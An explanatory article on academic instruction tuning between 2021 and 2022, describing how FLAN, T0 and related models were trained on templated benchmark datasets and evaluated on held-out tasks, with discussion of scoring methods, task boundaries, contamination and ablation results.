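# Cross-task zero-shot generalization as the goal of academic instruction-tuning research

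## Testing language models on tasks they were not trained for

Instruction tuning is the further training of a pretrained language model on many examples that pair a written instruction with a desired answer. Between 2021 and 2022, academic and public research groups produced a series of instruction-tuned models and evaluated them mainly on tasks left out of the training. A task here is a kind of language problem, such as translation or judging whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers call success on these held-out tasks cross-task generalization. In the strictest version, called zero-shot, the model gets an instruction but no worked examples. The best-known cases are Google's FLAN and the public model T0, both from autumn 2021.

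The test needs no human judges, anyone can rerun it, and it measures more than how well a model repeats tasks it was trained on. But most of the scores come from benchmark datasets with short reference answers, while people often want a story, advice or a conversation from a language model. This choice of test may have steered research before late 2022, though a shortage of public data and money might have led to the same research anyway. How much each mattered depends partly on technical details of the models and the scores.

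### Pretraining, prompting and fine-tuning

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so that the text in a large collection becomes more probable. For GPT-2 the job was, in the words of OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), "simply to predict the next word" in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole string:

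p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

A researcher can let a language model generate text token by token, or give it a finished string and compute the string's probability under the model. Much of the testing in 2021 used the second method.

A prompt is the text that a user gives the model to continue. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3 and the terms for prompts that later work adopted. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit, which for GPT-3 meant 10 to 100. The model's parameters stay the same in all three cases. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same three categories.

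Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes a model's parameters to make it more likely to produce the answer supplied for each input. Instruction tuning in the academic work of 2021 and 2022 was a form of SFT. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) defines instruction tuning as fine-tuning on a collection of natural language processing (NLP) tasks formatted with instructions. Much of the data was made from existing benchmarks with prompt templates. A template is a fixed wording with slots that a program fills from a dataset's entries, so one template can turn a whole dataset into instructions. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?", for which the desired answer is "yes", "maybe" or "no".

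Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) needs different data from instruction tuning. People compare answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Longpre and colleagues left RLHF out of their study partly because far less human-feedback data was public. The effects of the two methods also overlap, since *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) credits RLHF with a particular improvement in zero-shot ability.

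### The GPT-2 hypothesis and the GPT-3 scores

Researchers had usually built a system for a language task by collecting a dataset for it, training on one part and testing on another. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) objected that this produced "narrow experts" that were brittle when the data or the task changed slightly. The natural remedy was to train one system on many tasks, but there were too few datasets. The two most ambitious attempts had used 10 and 17 pairs of dataset and training objective. Radford and colleagues reasoned that if each pair counts as one training example in learning how to learn, a general system might need hundreds or thousands of pairs.

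A system for one task estimates p(output | input). A general system has to estimate p(output | input, task), since the same paragraph might need translating or summarizing. The task can be specified in words, so a single text can contain the task, the input and the output. If a text consists of "translate to French", an English sentence and its French equivalent, predicting the last part well amounts to translating. The web contains many accidental examples of this kind. In one page from GPT-2's training data, a speaker complains about the word "perfume" and says that the French "parfum" is better. Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would learn to perform such tasks in order to predict the text better, and they called this unsupervised multitask learning.

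Supervised training on the translation exercise optimizes the same quantity as next-word prediction, but over only part of the sequence, so a model that reached the best possible value on all of the text would also reach it on the exercise. This argument does not establish whether training gets close to that point in practice. In preliminary experiments, learning was much slower than with explicit supervision.

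Radford and colleagues also considered training models through dialogue, which Jason Weston had proposed in 2016. They found the approach attractive but worried that it was "overly restrictive", because the internet holds a vast amount of information that a model can use without any interaction. This concern was about the supply of training text, not how to evaluate a trained model.

The results for GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, were uneven. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about documents, it scored 55 F1, a measure of word overlap with reference answers on which people score about 89. That matched or beat three of four baseline systems without using their 127,000 training examples. When "TL;DR:" was added after a news article, GPT-2 produced something like a summary, though its average ROUGE score barely beat that of three sentences picked at random from the article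 (21.4 against 21.0). Without the hint, the score fell to 15.0, which is fair evidence that a few characters can prompt a model to perform a task. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, GPT-2 answered 4.1% correctly, but the prompt included example questions and answers, so by later definitions this was a few-shot result. Brown and colleagues chose new terms partly because the older phrase "zero-shot transfer" did not clearly distinguish prompts with examples from prompts without them.

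GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and its developers tested it in all three prompt settings on more than two dozen datasets:

| Benchmark | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (F1) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| TriviaQA (% correct) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Natural Questions (% correct) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| WebQuestions (% correct) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |

Worked examples in the prompt nearly tripled GPT-3's score on WebQuestions, although they teach the model few new facts. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions or the style of the answers were unfamiliar to GPT-3. Examples also helped on LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage. GPT-2 often produced a valid continuation that was not a last word, and GPT-3's score rose from 76.2% zero-shot to 86.4% when fill-in-the-blank examples showed it that one final word was required. Brown and colleagues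 called the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases, since even a person may not know what format an answer should take. A zero-shot benchmark score therefore depends on both how well a model solves the problem and how well it guesses what the dataset's creators wanted, and extra training on benchmark data could improve either.

Human judges in the GPT-3 study found it difficult to tell generated news articles from articles written by people. They were judging where a text came from, which is different from judging whether an answer is useful.

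In October 2021, Sanh and colleagues took up the GPT-2 hypothesis and asked how implicit the multitask learning was. Many websites are lists of trivia questions with answers, which are effectively training data for question answering. Sanh and colleagues argued that if much of a model's zero-shot ability comes from such pages, deliberately training on many explicit tasks might produce that ability in a smaller model. "Held out" therefore has a limited sense in these studies, because researchers could keep a task out of the instruction tuning but had much less control over pretraining. For example, a filtering bug left some test material in GPT-3's training data, and retraining would have cost too much.

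### From new datasets to new tasks

The first efforts towards explicit multitask training tested models on tasks closer to those they were trained on. *UnifiedQA* (Khashabi, Min and colleagues, 2020) trained one question-answering model on eight datasets in four formats: copying a span from a passage, answering in free wording, choosing from a list, and answering yes or no. The model generalized well to 12 datasets it had never seen. However, all 12 were question-answering datasets in formats used in training, so the test did not measure generalization to a new task. The reference answers were also very short, averaging fewer than seven tokens in all but one of the datasets the paper describes.

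*CrossFit* (Ye, Lin and Ren, 2021) widened the range to 160 tasks, including classification, question answering and text generation. It counted each dataset as a task, but some of its training and test splits held out a whole family of tasks. In one split, the model trained on 57 classification tasks and was tested on eight datasets of natural language inference, which means judging whether one statement follows from another. Multitask training beforehand improved results on those eight by an average of 17% over a model without it. CrossFit was still not a zero-shot test, because the model first trained on a few labelled examples of each test task, 16 per class for classification and 32 for most other tasks. The inputs also included no full instructions.

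The first version of Natural Instructions, also from April 2021, added instructions to this kind of test. In *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) collected the guidelines that researchers had written for the crowdworkers who produced nine existing datasets. They split each job into its steps, which gave them 61 tasks, such as writing a question about a passage or writing a plausible wrong answer. Each task had a definition, a list of things to avoid, and good and bad examples. In the main experiment, they trained BART, a model with 140 million parameters, on 49 of the tasks and tested it on the other 12. BART scored 13 on ROUGE-L without instructions and 32 with them. Adding more training tasks improved its performance only when it was given the instructions.

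GPT-3, more than a thousand times larger and without this training, scored 24 on the same test. The ranking reversed when Mishra and colleagues removed the bad examples from the instructions, with BART rising to 35 and GPT-3 to 44. The main result was also not zero-shot, because the instructions contained good examples, although BART still scored 30 when given only a one-line prompt and a definition. Separate BART models, each trained on one task's own data, averaged 66, so there was still much room for improvement.

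### The test in symbols

Mishra and colleagues gave the test the form that Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, later reused. Each task t has an instruction I, a set of inputs X and a set of outputs Y. The researcher divides the tasks into a seen set S and an unseen set U with no task in common, and trains the model M on S. For each task in U the model must then satisfy

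M(I, x) = y

for pairs of input x and reference output y. Ordinary supervised learning asks only for M(x) = y on fresh examples of a task the model has practised. Here the instruction, together with any examples in it, is the only information about what to do. Exact equality is seldom a sensible demand, so a scoring function s gives partial or full credit, and in its simplest form the reported result is

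score(M) = average over tasks in U of [average over pairs (x, y) of s(M(I, x), y)]

Each part of this leaves room for choice, beginning with how to separate S from U. Sanh and colleagues used "task" for a general ability that several datasets test, and acknowledged that such groupings are fuzzy. Natural Instructions counted writing questions for different datasets as separate tasks. Its held-out tasks posed different challenges, because some had close relatives in the training set and others had none. The main split held out two of the 13 question-writing tasks, so the model trained on the other 11. Both verification tasks were held out, and BART scored 7 on them with full instructions and 7 with none. GPT-3 scored only 11. Mishra and colleagues suspect that the verification tasks are inherently harder, partly because they differ so much from the rest.

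Averaging hides such differences, since the overall average of 32 also includes a 52 for classification. Averaging is also a problem when tasks use different measures, such as accuracy and ROUGE, so Ye and colleagues averaged relative gains instead of raw scores. In their example, one task improves from 50 to 70 (up 40%) and another drops from 40 to 30 (down 25%), for an average gain of 7.5%.

The test can run without people only if a program can compute the function s. Mishra and colleagues excluded tasks without a reasonably reliable automatic score from the test set, though such tasks could still be used for training. With that decision, the available automatic scores began to determine which tasks counted as evidence of generalization.

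### Three ways of scoring

**Rank classification** suits tasks with a fixed list of permitted answers. The program takes the permitted answer with the highest probability as the model's choice. Suppose the question is whether one sentence follows from another, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.02, "no" 0.01 and all other text together 0.97. The program selects "yes". If the dataset's label is "yes", the answer counts as fully correct, just as it would if the probabilities were 0.98 and 0.01. Brown and colleagues scored GPT-3's multiple-choice answers this way, usually adjusting for length because a longer answer's probability is a product of more factors and so tends to be lower. Sanh and colleagues used the same method for T0 without the adjustment. The method always yields a valid choice, and random guessing between two balanced options gives a clear baseline of 50%.

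**ROUGE-L** applies to text that the model has actually written. It finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and a reference share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the answer, recall is the same length divided by the length of the reference, and F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

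If a reference has five words and a 50-word answer contains all five in order, precision is 5/50 = 0.1 and recall is 5/5 = 1, so the ROUGE-L F1 score is 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18. An answer with only those five words, in the same order, would score 1. Wang and colleagues preferred ROUGE-L to ranking the options because they considered it more realistic to have the model produce an answer without being given options.

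**Preference evaluation** needs no reference answer. A person, or a model used in place of one, compares two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Suppose judges compare a model with a fixed rival on 200 requests and prefer the model 110 times and the rival 70 times, with 20 ties. The model's win rate is 110/200, or 55%. It would be 60% if each tie counted as half a win and 61% if ties were dropped, so a win rate is hard to interpret without knowing how ties were counted. With 200 comparisons, the 95% margin of error around 55% is about seven points either way. Human comparisons also cost money for every new model, whereas a program can recompute the other two scores at almost no cost.

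### What each score leaves out

In the rank-classification example, the score is the same whether the 0.97 belongs to "Certainly" and "It does" or to text unrelated to the question. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how this can also count against a model. Asked what a man should use to submerge himself in water, with "whirlpool bath" and "puddle" among the options, a model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", which is correct but not on the list. "Whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase and may receive less of the remaining probability than "puddle".

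Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, showed that such competition cannot change the choice if the probability outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two options. With "whirlpool bath" at 0.55 and "puddle" at 0.35, the remaining 0.10 is less than the gap of 0.20, so competition cannot change the choice. In the yes/no example, the probability outside the list is 0.97 and the gap is 0.01, so it could. For instruction-tuned models that saw the options and two worked examples, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that competition could have affected at most 5% of cases on three datasets. The yes/no example is therefore an unfair picture of a well-tuned model under good conditions. It may fit an untuned baseline better, which matters because the reported benefit of instruction tuning is usually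 the difference between the two. The larger omission, which better calibration would not fix, is that the model never has to write anything, so its score does not reflect whether its answers would ramble, strike the wrong tone or fail to stop.

ROUGE-L does penalize rambling, but it also penalizes any useful explanation beyond the reference. It also treats all words as equally important. If the reference is "The meeting is on Tuesday", the answer "The meeting is on Thursday" shares four words of five and scores 0.8, while "It takes place Tuesday" is right and scores 0.22. Wang and colleagues report that ROUGE-L ranks models in much the same order as accuracy does on classification tasks. That is reassuring for tasks with one-word labels as answers but little help for open-ended requests, since two excellent letters to a landlord may have hardly a phrase in common.

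Judges can compare two letters, but their preference does not show that either is accurate, and a judge who does not know the subject may prefer a confident mistake to a cautious but correct statement. A win rate also depends on the requests, the judges and, most of all, the opposing model. Winning 55% of comparisons against a weak model may be a poorer result than winning 45% against a strong one, so win rates alone cannot rank models from studies that used different opponents.

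## FLAN: holding out one kind of task at a time

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google (2021) ran the held-out-task test on a pretrained model with 137 billion parameters, nearly as large as GPT-3. They tuned the model on dozens of existing datasets rewritten as instructions, then tested it on kinds of task they had kept out of the tuning. They called the tuned model FLAN, for Finetuned Language Net.

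Wei and colleagues hoped to make large models "more accessible to non-technical users". To get an answer from a model that had only been pretrained, users had to write the beginning of a document that would naturally continue with the answer. When Wei and colleagues gave their base model the sentence "The dog runs" and asked it to translate the sentence into French, the model continued with "The dog runs after the cat".

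### Turning 62 datasets into instructions

The base model, LaMDA-PT, was Google's dialogue system LaMDA before it was fine-tuned for dialogue. It was pretrained on 2.49 trillion tokens of text from web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia, about 10% of it not in English.

Wei and colleagues sorted 62 public datasets into 12 clusters by kind of task. Eleven were natural language inference (also called entailment), reading comprehension, commonsense reasoning, reading comprehension with commonsense, sentiment analysis, closed-book question answering, paraphrase detection, coreference resolution (working out what a pronoun refers to), translation, summarization, and turning structured data into text. The twelfth held miscellaneous datasets. The researchers wrote ten templates by hand for each dataset. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a negative film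 review instead of classifying one.

Some datasets had a few hundred training examples and others more than ten million. Wei and colleagues kept at most 30,000 from each, and sampled dataset i, with nᵢ examples, in the proportion

wᵢ = min(nᵢ, 3000) / Σⱼ min(nⱼ, 3000)

A dataset with 30,000 examples therefore appeared in training no more often than one with 3,000, and a dataset with 250 appeared a twelfth as often. The tuning added less than 2% to the number of training steps used in pretraining.

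### What counted as unseen

Earlier researchers defined an unseen task more loosely. *Adapting Language Models for Zero-shot Learning by Meta-tuning* (Zhong, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports that previous work on zero-shot classification had kept only the same label or the same dataset out of training. Zhong and colleagues also kept out similar datasets, which they identified by descriptive tags, but their tasks were all yes/no classification. They explained that any definition is open to dispute. If different labels and texts are enough to make a new task, nearly every dataset is its own task, yet all datasets can also be rewritten as question answering and so counted as one task.

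In the wider collections from the same spring, Mishra and colleagues' main split left tasks closely related to some test tasks in the training set. Ye and colleagues held out every entailment dataset in one split, but the sizes of their splits imply that four paraphrase datasets remained in training.

Wei and colleagues counted a dataset as unseen only if the tuning included nothing from any cluster it belonged to. Bosma and Wei (2021), in *Introducing FLAN*, explain that training on one question-answering dataset might help a model with another and skew the results. A model tuned on all 12 clusters would have left nothing to test, so Wei and colleagues tuned a separate model for each cluster they wanted to evaluate. "FLAN" therefore refers to several models with different training data.

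It is hard to say how much a looser rule inflates scores. When Zhong and colleagues let similar datasets back into training, their average score rose by only 0.7 percentage points, though they suspected that their collection was too small to contain many similar datasets. *The Right Time Matters* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reported a clearer effect in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The model's error on test tasks fell suddenly when training reached examples that resembled the test set, and the researchers concluded that such generalization is not truly "zero-shot". However, they had divided their tasks between training and testing at random, so similar tasks could end up on both sides, which FLAN's clusters were meant to prevent. They also made a more general point that applies to FLAN, which is that people draw the boundaries between tasks, and a training example can resemble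 a test example from a different task.

### One entailment question from start to finish

CommitmentBank is an entailment dataset in which each item has a short text and a statement that may or may not follow from it. To test FLAN on it, Wei and colleagues removed all the entailment datasets from the training data. They also removed the paraphrase datasets, because two sentences with the same meaning follow from each other. They then tuned the base model on the other clusters.

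In one test item, a speaker describes riding an exercise bike and says "I can't say that I really enjoy it". The prompt contains this text, the question of whether we can conclude that "she really enjoys it", and three permitted answers: "Yes", "No" and "It's impossible to say". The correct answer is "No".

The test set has only 56 such items, so each one is worth almost two percentage points. FLAN averaged 64.1% across the templates, against 33.3% for random guessing and 42.9% for the base model. The standard deviation between templates was 14.7 points. With the template that had done best on 50 separate labelled examples, FLAN scored 83.9%. On this dataset, choosing a good template made almost as much difference as instruction tuning.

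The reading comprehension datasets stayed in the training mixture for this test. One of them, BoolQ, pairs a passage with a yes/no question. The sample BoolQ prompt that Wei and colleagues print gives the passage, then a question beginning "Can we conclude that", then the options "no" and "yes". This is almost the same format as the entailment prompt, so the tuned model had already trained on something close to entailment. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that grouping tasks is partly subjective, and note that sentiment analysis could count as a small part of reading comprehension. Their test was still stricter than the earlier ones, but the held-out cluster was sometimes similar to clusters used in training.

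Holding out a cluster also did not keep its test text out of the pretraining data. Wei and colleagues searched that data for long word sequences from the test sets and found overlaps for 986 of the 1,000 questions in the first part of ANLI, another entailment dataset. About 97% of these overlaps were in the passages and not in the statements to be judged, so they probably revealed little about the answers. Across the datasets, FLAN's scores were not consistently lower on the questions without overlaps.

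### The OPTIONS suffix

The exercise-bike prompt ends with what Wei and colleagues call the OPTIONS suffix, which is the word OPTIONS and a list of the permitted answers. They added it to classification tasks because rank classification can give a misleading result when a model spreads its probability over several ways of saying "yes". With the list in the prompt, a tuned model can put its probability on the exact wordings that the program will compare.

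The suffix made the benchmark scores a better measure of whether the model had solved the problem. It also made the test less like ordinary use, because people rarely list the acceptable replies when they ask for advice.

### Results on 25 datasets

The main comparison covers 25 datasets for which GPT-3 scores already existed. The table shows 12 of them, including all seven that test commonsense or coreference. FLAN's scores are averages over templates. All scores are percentages of correct answers except those for translation, which use BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

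| Dataset | Base model, zero-shot | FLAN, zero-shot | GPT-3, zero-shot | GPT-3, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, part 3 (entailment) | 39.3 | 47.0 | 34.5 | 40.2 |
| CommitmentBank (entailment) | 42.9 | 64.1 | 46.4 | 82.1 |
| OpenbookQA (science questions) | 41.8 | 77.4 | 57.6 | 65.4 |
| Natural Questions | 3.2 | 18.6 | 14.6 | 29.9 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 7.2 | 35.5 | 21.2 | 39.2 |
| StoryCloze | 79.5 | 92.2 | 83.2 | 87.7 |
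| CoPA | 90.0 | 90.6 | 91.0 | 92.0 |
| PiQA | 80.3 | 80.9 | 81.0 | 82.3 |
| HellaSwag | 57.0 | 56.4 | 78.9 | 79.3 |
| ReCoRD | 87.8 | 67.8 | 90.2 | 89.0 |
| WSC273 | 81.0 | 80.8 | 88.3 | 88.6 |
| Winogrande | 68.3 | 67.3 | 70.2 | 77.7 |

FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of the 25 datasets. The first version of the paper gave 19, because Wei and colleagues had tested FLAN on a different set of TriviaQA questions from the one used for GPT-3. The count of 20 uses the template that did best on labelled development examples, so it is not strictly zero-shot. Averaging FLAN's results over templates removes its lead on Winogrande and lowers the count to 19.

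The two models also differed in size and pretraining data, so comparing FLAN with its base model better shows what the tuning did. In translation from French, tuning raised the score from 7.2 to 35.5. But the base model reached 34.7 when its prompt contained five worked examples, so it could already translate French, and instruction tuning mostly had the same effect as the examples. On OpenbookQA, worked examples brought the base model only to 50.6, far below FLAN's 77.4, so the tuning seems to have added more there. Part of that gap may come from the prompts, however, because Wei and colleagues gave the base model the prompts written for GPT-3 without adapting them or adding the OPTIONS suffix.

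FLAN beat its base model on only three of the seven commonsense and coreference datasets. Two of those gains were 0.6 points, which is less than one of CoPA's 100 questions. Wei and colleagues point out that five of the seven datasets (all but CoPA and StoryCloze) are already phrased as text to continue, so an instruction adds little. The OPTIONS suffix lowered the scores on these five, and the published results for them omit it. This explanation fits the small changes on PiQA, HellaSwag and WSC273, but not the 20-point loss on ReCoRD. It also fits StoryCloze poorly, because choosing the next sentence of a story is a kind of text continuation too, yet FLAN gained almost 13 points on it.

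### More clusters, larger models, no instructions

Three ablations, experiments that change or remove one part of the method, addressed where the gains came from.

In the first, Wei and colleagues held out entailment, closed-book question answering and commonsense reasoning together, and tuned models on between one and seven of the remaining clusters. The average score on the held-out clusters rose as they added clusters, although sentiment analysis contributed very little. Scores were still rising at seven clusters, which they took as a sign that more kinds of task would help further. Adding clusters also added datasets, and in a follow-up experiment, using four datasets per cluster instead of one improved results by almost 10% on average. The number of templates per dataset hardly mattered. Wei and colleagues had written ten per dataset to keep the model from overfitting to particular wordings,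 and they call the small effect "striking". These results gave researchers more reason to collect new datasets than to write more phrasings for existing ones.

The second ablation varied model size from 422 million to 137 billion parameters. Tuning improved results on held-out tasks for the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but worsened results for those with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning about 40 training tasks may use up a small model's capacity, while a large model has room left to learn how to follow instructions in general. They tested only one division of the clusters, and say that averaging over several would have been better.

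Later experiments show that instruction tuning does not always hurt small models. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (Kung and Peng, 2023), it improved a 770-million-parameter model's results on unseen tasks. In experiments by He et al., a 7-billion-parameter model's scores rose from about 15 to over 35 after training on just 160 examples. Both studies used base models and data that differed from FLAN's, so they do not explain why FLAN's small models got worse, but they do rule out a general size threshold for instruction tuning.

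The third ablation removed the instructions from the training data to test whether training on many tasks would be enough without them. In one version, each example contained only an input and an output, such as an English sentence and its French translation. In another, each input began with a label giving the task and dataset. The scores below are averages over four held-out clusters.

| Training prompts | Test prompts | Average score |
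|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Instructions | 55.2 |
| Inputs only | Instructions | 37.3 |
| Task and dataset name | Instructions | 46.6 |
| Task and dataset name | Task and dataset name | 47.0 |

Instructions clearly helped, but the comparison does not show that the model used everything in them. On entailment, a model trained and tested with dataset names scored higher than one given full instructions (60.2 against 56.2), largely because of one high score on CommitmentBank, which has 56 questions.

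Kung and Peng looked more closely at which parts of an instruction matter, using the later Super-NaturalInstructions data. For classification tasks they replaced each definition with a list of permitted labels, and for most other tasks they deleted it. Models tuned this way did almost as well as models tuned with the full definitions. They also found that random guessing among the permitted labels scored 42.6%, while a model tuned on one example per task scored 43% and an untuned model about 13%. With little training data, most of the apparent gain could come from learning to give an answer in the right form. Yin, Vig and colleagues reached a similar result in *Did You Read the Instructions?* (2023) by deleting parts of task definitions. Scores fell substantially only when they removed the description of the output, especially the labels.

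These findings suggest that the OPTIONS suffix may have been one of the most useful parts of a FLAN prompt, but they don't show that FLAN only learned a format. FLAN scored 77% on OpenbookQA, where guessing among the four options would score 25%. Kung and Peng's prompts also contained two worked examples, from which a model could infer the task without a definition. FLAN's zero-shot prompts had no examples, so the model had to rely more on the instructions.

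### What the experiment left unscored

Bosma and Wei say they reused existing datasets because writing a new set of instructions would have taken considerable resources, and used established benchmarks so they could compare their model with existing ones. Both choices favoured tasks that other researchers had already turned into datasets with reference answers. Of the 25 datasets in the main comparison, 17 have a fixed list of answers for each question, and the other eight are two sets of factual questions and six translation tests. None involves holding a conversation, and no one judged which of two answers was more helpful.

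FLAN was trained on a wider range of tasks than it was tested on. The training data included two sets of conversational questions and 11 summarization datasets, but Wei and colleagues left the evaluation of summaries for later because most of the source texts were longer than FLAN's limit of 1,024 tokens. They did test FLAN on turning structured data into sentences, but left those datasets out of the main 25 because there were no GPT-3 results to compare with. The headline count therefore doesn't show that FLAN had more trouble when it had to write. On WebNLG, one of the structured-data datasets, zero-shot FLAN scored 43.4 on ROUGE-L, while the untuned base model scored 56.5 with three worked examples.

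An appendix added in a later revision shows FLAN handling open-ended requests, including recommendations and a story about a carrot, but gives no scores for them. Wei and colleagues generated 16 versions of the story and printed the one to which the model assigned the highest probability, so it is weak evidence of how the model typically answers. They also printed some failures. FLAN could not return the second word of a sentence, and when told to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question instead. A model can fail to follow simple instructions like these and still score well on most of the 25 benchmarks.

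Wei and colleagues also list as a limitation that FLAN's instructions were short, usually a single sentence, and described well-known tasks. Other tasks might need long explanations with examples. Mishra and colleagues similarly criticize FLAN's instructions because Google's researchers wrote them after the datasets existed, whereas the crowdworker guidelines in Natural Instructions came before the data and defined each task more fully.

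In 2021 Wei and colleagues also mentioned the Instruct Series, a product OpenAI was testing. It had no research paper yet, but its goals seemed to them similar to FLAN's. OpenAI evaluated its models by asking people which answers they preferred, and in 2022 it evaluated a model trained on FLAN's data in the same way, using requests from OpenAI's customers.

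## T0: the same test with a smaller public model

In October 2021, about a month after the FLAN paper, Sanh and colleagues released T0, a model with 11 billion parameters, tuned and tested in much the same way. They belonged to BigScience, a year-long project that Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face started so that researchers could study large language models in public, outside the big technology companies. About 600 people from 50 countries took part.

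Sanh and colleagues mainly asked whether explicit multitask training could give a much smaller model the zero-shot ability that GPT-3 seemed to have picked up by accident. They also asked whether training on many wordings would make a model less sensitive to how someone phrases a request.

The experiment was cheap compared with pretraining. One run took 27 hours on a cluster of Google's AI chips, and a Google research programme donated the computing time. Sanh and colleagues expected that dozens of organizations could repeat the work and that money would be the main barrier.

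### Prompts from an open call

T0 started from T5, a Google model with an encoder that reads the whole input and a decoder that then writes the output token by token. GPT-3 and FLAN's base model have only a decoder. Google had pretrained T5 on a trillion tokens by deleting short spans of text and training the model to fill them in, which is called masked language modelling. Filling gaps is unlike answering a request, so Sanh and colleagues used a version of T5 that had been further trained on 100 billion tokens to predict the next word. Their baseline was the same version without instruction tuning.

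The instructions came from an open call for prompt templates, to which 36 people from 24 institutions contributed. The resulting collection, the Public Pool of Prompts (P3), soon held 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets. The prompts had to be grammatical and clear to a fluent English speaker unfamiliar with the task, but otherwise the organizers encouraged variety. One prompt for a dataset of duplicate questions begins "I'm an administrator on the website Quora" and asks whether two posts can be merged.

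The rules were stricter about answers. *PromptSource* (Nayak, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes the tool that contributors used and its guidelines, which required the target text to contain only the answer, without an opening such as "The answer is", because variations in answer format had caused ambiguity in training. The rule solved that problem, but it also meant that P3 trained models to give bare answers.

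### Four held-out tasks and one model

Sanh and colleagues used 62 of the datasets and sorted them into 12 tasks, mainly by format. Multiple-choice questions were one task, and questions answered by copying from a passage were another. They considered grouping by skill but found no workable boundary for skills such as commonsense reasoning. GPT-3's developers had classified a set of school science questions as commonsense reasoning, but Sanh and colleagues found most of them hard to answer.

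T0 trained on 39 datasets from eight tasks. The other four tasks, with 11 datasets, were for testing:

- natural language inference (entailment)
- coreference resolution
- sentence completion, which means choosing the most plausible continuation
- word sense disambiguation, which means deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences

A single model took all four tests, whereas Wei and colleagues had tuned a separate FLAN model for each cluster they held out.

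The two groups also disagreed about which tasks were too similar to entailment. Wei and colleagues removed paraphrase datasets from training before testing on entailment, but Sanh and colleagues trained T0 on three of them. They argued that a paraphrase requires each sentence to follow from the other, while entailment requires only that one follow from the other. A member of their group checked two of the entailment datasets by hand and found almost no entailed sentences that were also paraphrases. They did, however, hold out sentence completion, partly because it might be too similar to entailment.

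The T0 evaluation also included 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a community collection of unusual and difficult problems such as logic puzzles and telling true statements from common misconceptions. Two further models, T0+ and T0++, trained on more data. T0+ added datasets that GPT-3's developers had used for testing, and T0++ added most of SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding benchmarks. For T0++, only entailment and BIG-bench remained as held-out tests.

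Sanh and colleagues measured accuracy on all 11 main datasets, using rank classification wherever a question came with fixed options. For each dataset, they reported the median score over all its prompts and the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the scores. They did not use labelled examples to choose the best prompt, which Wei and colleagues had done for FLAN's headline count, so T0's test was closer to a true zero-shot test.

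### Results against GPT-3

T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on nine of the 11 datasets, though it has only a sixteenth as many parameters. The table shows seven of these datasets, with the median score across prompts for T5 and T0, and the published single-prompt score for GPT-3.

| Dataset | T5 before tuning | T0 | GPT-3, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommitmentBank (entailment) | 33.9 | 78.6 | 46.4 |
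| RTE (entailment) | 51.8 | 81.2 | 63.5 |
| ANLI, part 3 (entailment) | 33.8 | 42.4 | 34.5 |
| StoryCloze (completion) | 48.9 | 94.7 | 83.2 |
| CoPA (completion) | 55.0 | 90.8 | 91.0 |
| HellaSwag (completion) | 27.7 | 33.7 | 78.9 |
| Winogrande (coreference) | 50.7 | 60.5 | 70.2 |

The untuned T5 model was close to random guessing on all seven, so nearly all of T0's ability on this test came from the tuning. GPT-3's prompts may also have given it an advantage. When Sanh and colleagues tested GPT-3 on RTE with ten prompts, the one its developers had published scored 58.8%, and the other nine had a median of 53%, about chance level.

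T0's poor result on HellaSwag was partly due to the prompt format. Removing the instruction and leaving only the text to continue raised its score from 34% to 58%, about the same as FLAN's. The same change made little difference on Winogrande.

On BIG-bench, the best of the three T0 models beat Google's untuned baseline models on 13 of the 14 tasks. This count is generous because it uses the best of three models. On five tasks, T5 and all three T0 models scored between 45% and 55%, about what guessing would score on a question with two possible answers. The gains were larger on other tasks, such as one about describing computer code, where T5 scored 18%, T0 37% and T0++ 58%.

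More prompts per dataset helped. A model trained with one prompt for each dataset already scored 79% on RTE. With an average of 5.7 prompts per dataset, the median score rose on eight of the 11 evaluation datasets and the spread between prompts narrowed on seven. Wei and colleagues had found that the number of templates hardly mattered. Sanh and colleagues suspected their prompts were more varied than FLAN's, but they did not test this.

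The evidence on adding datasets is less consistent. Sanh and colleagues write that the median rose on all five entailment tests from T0 to T0+, but in their full table it fell on three, including from 81% to 65% on RTE. T0++ did beat T0 on all five.

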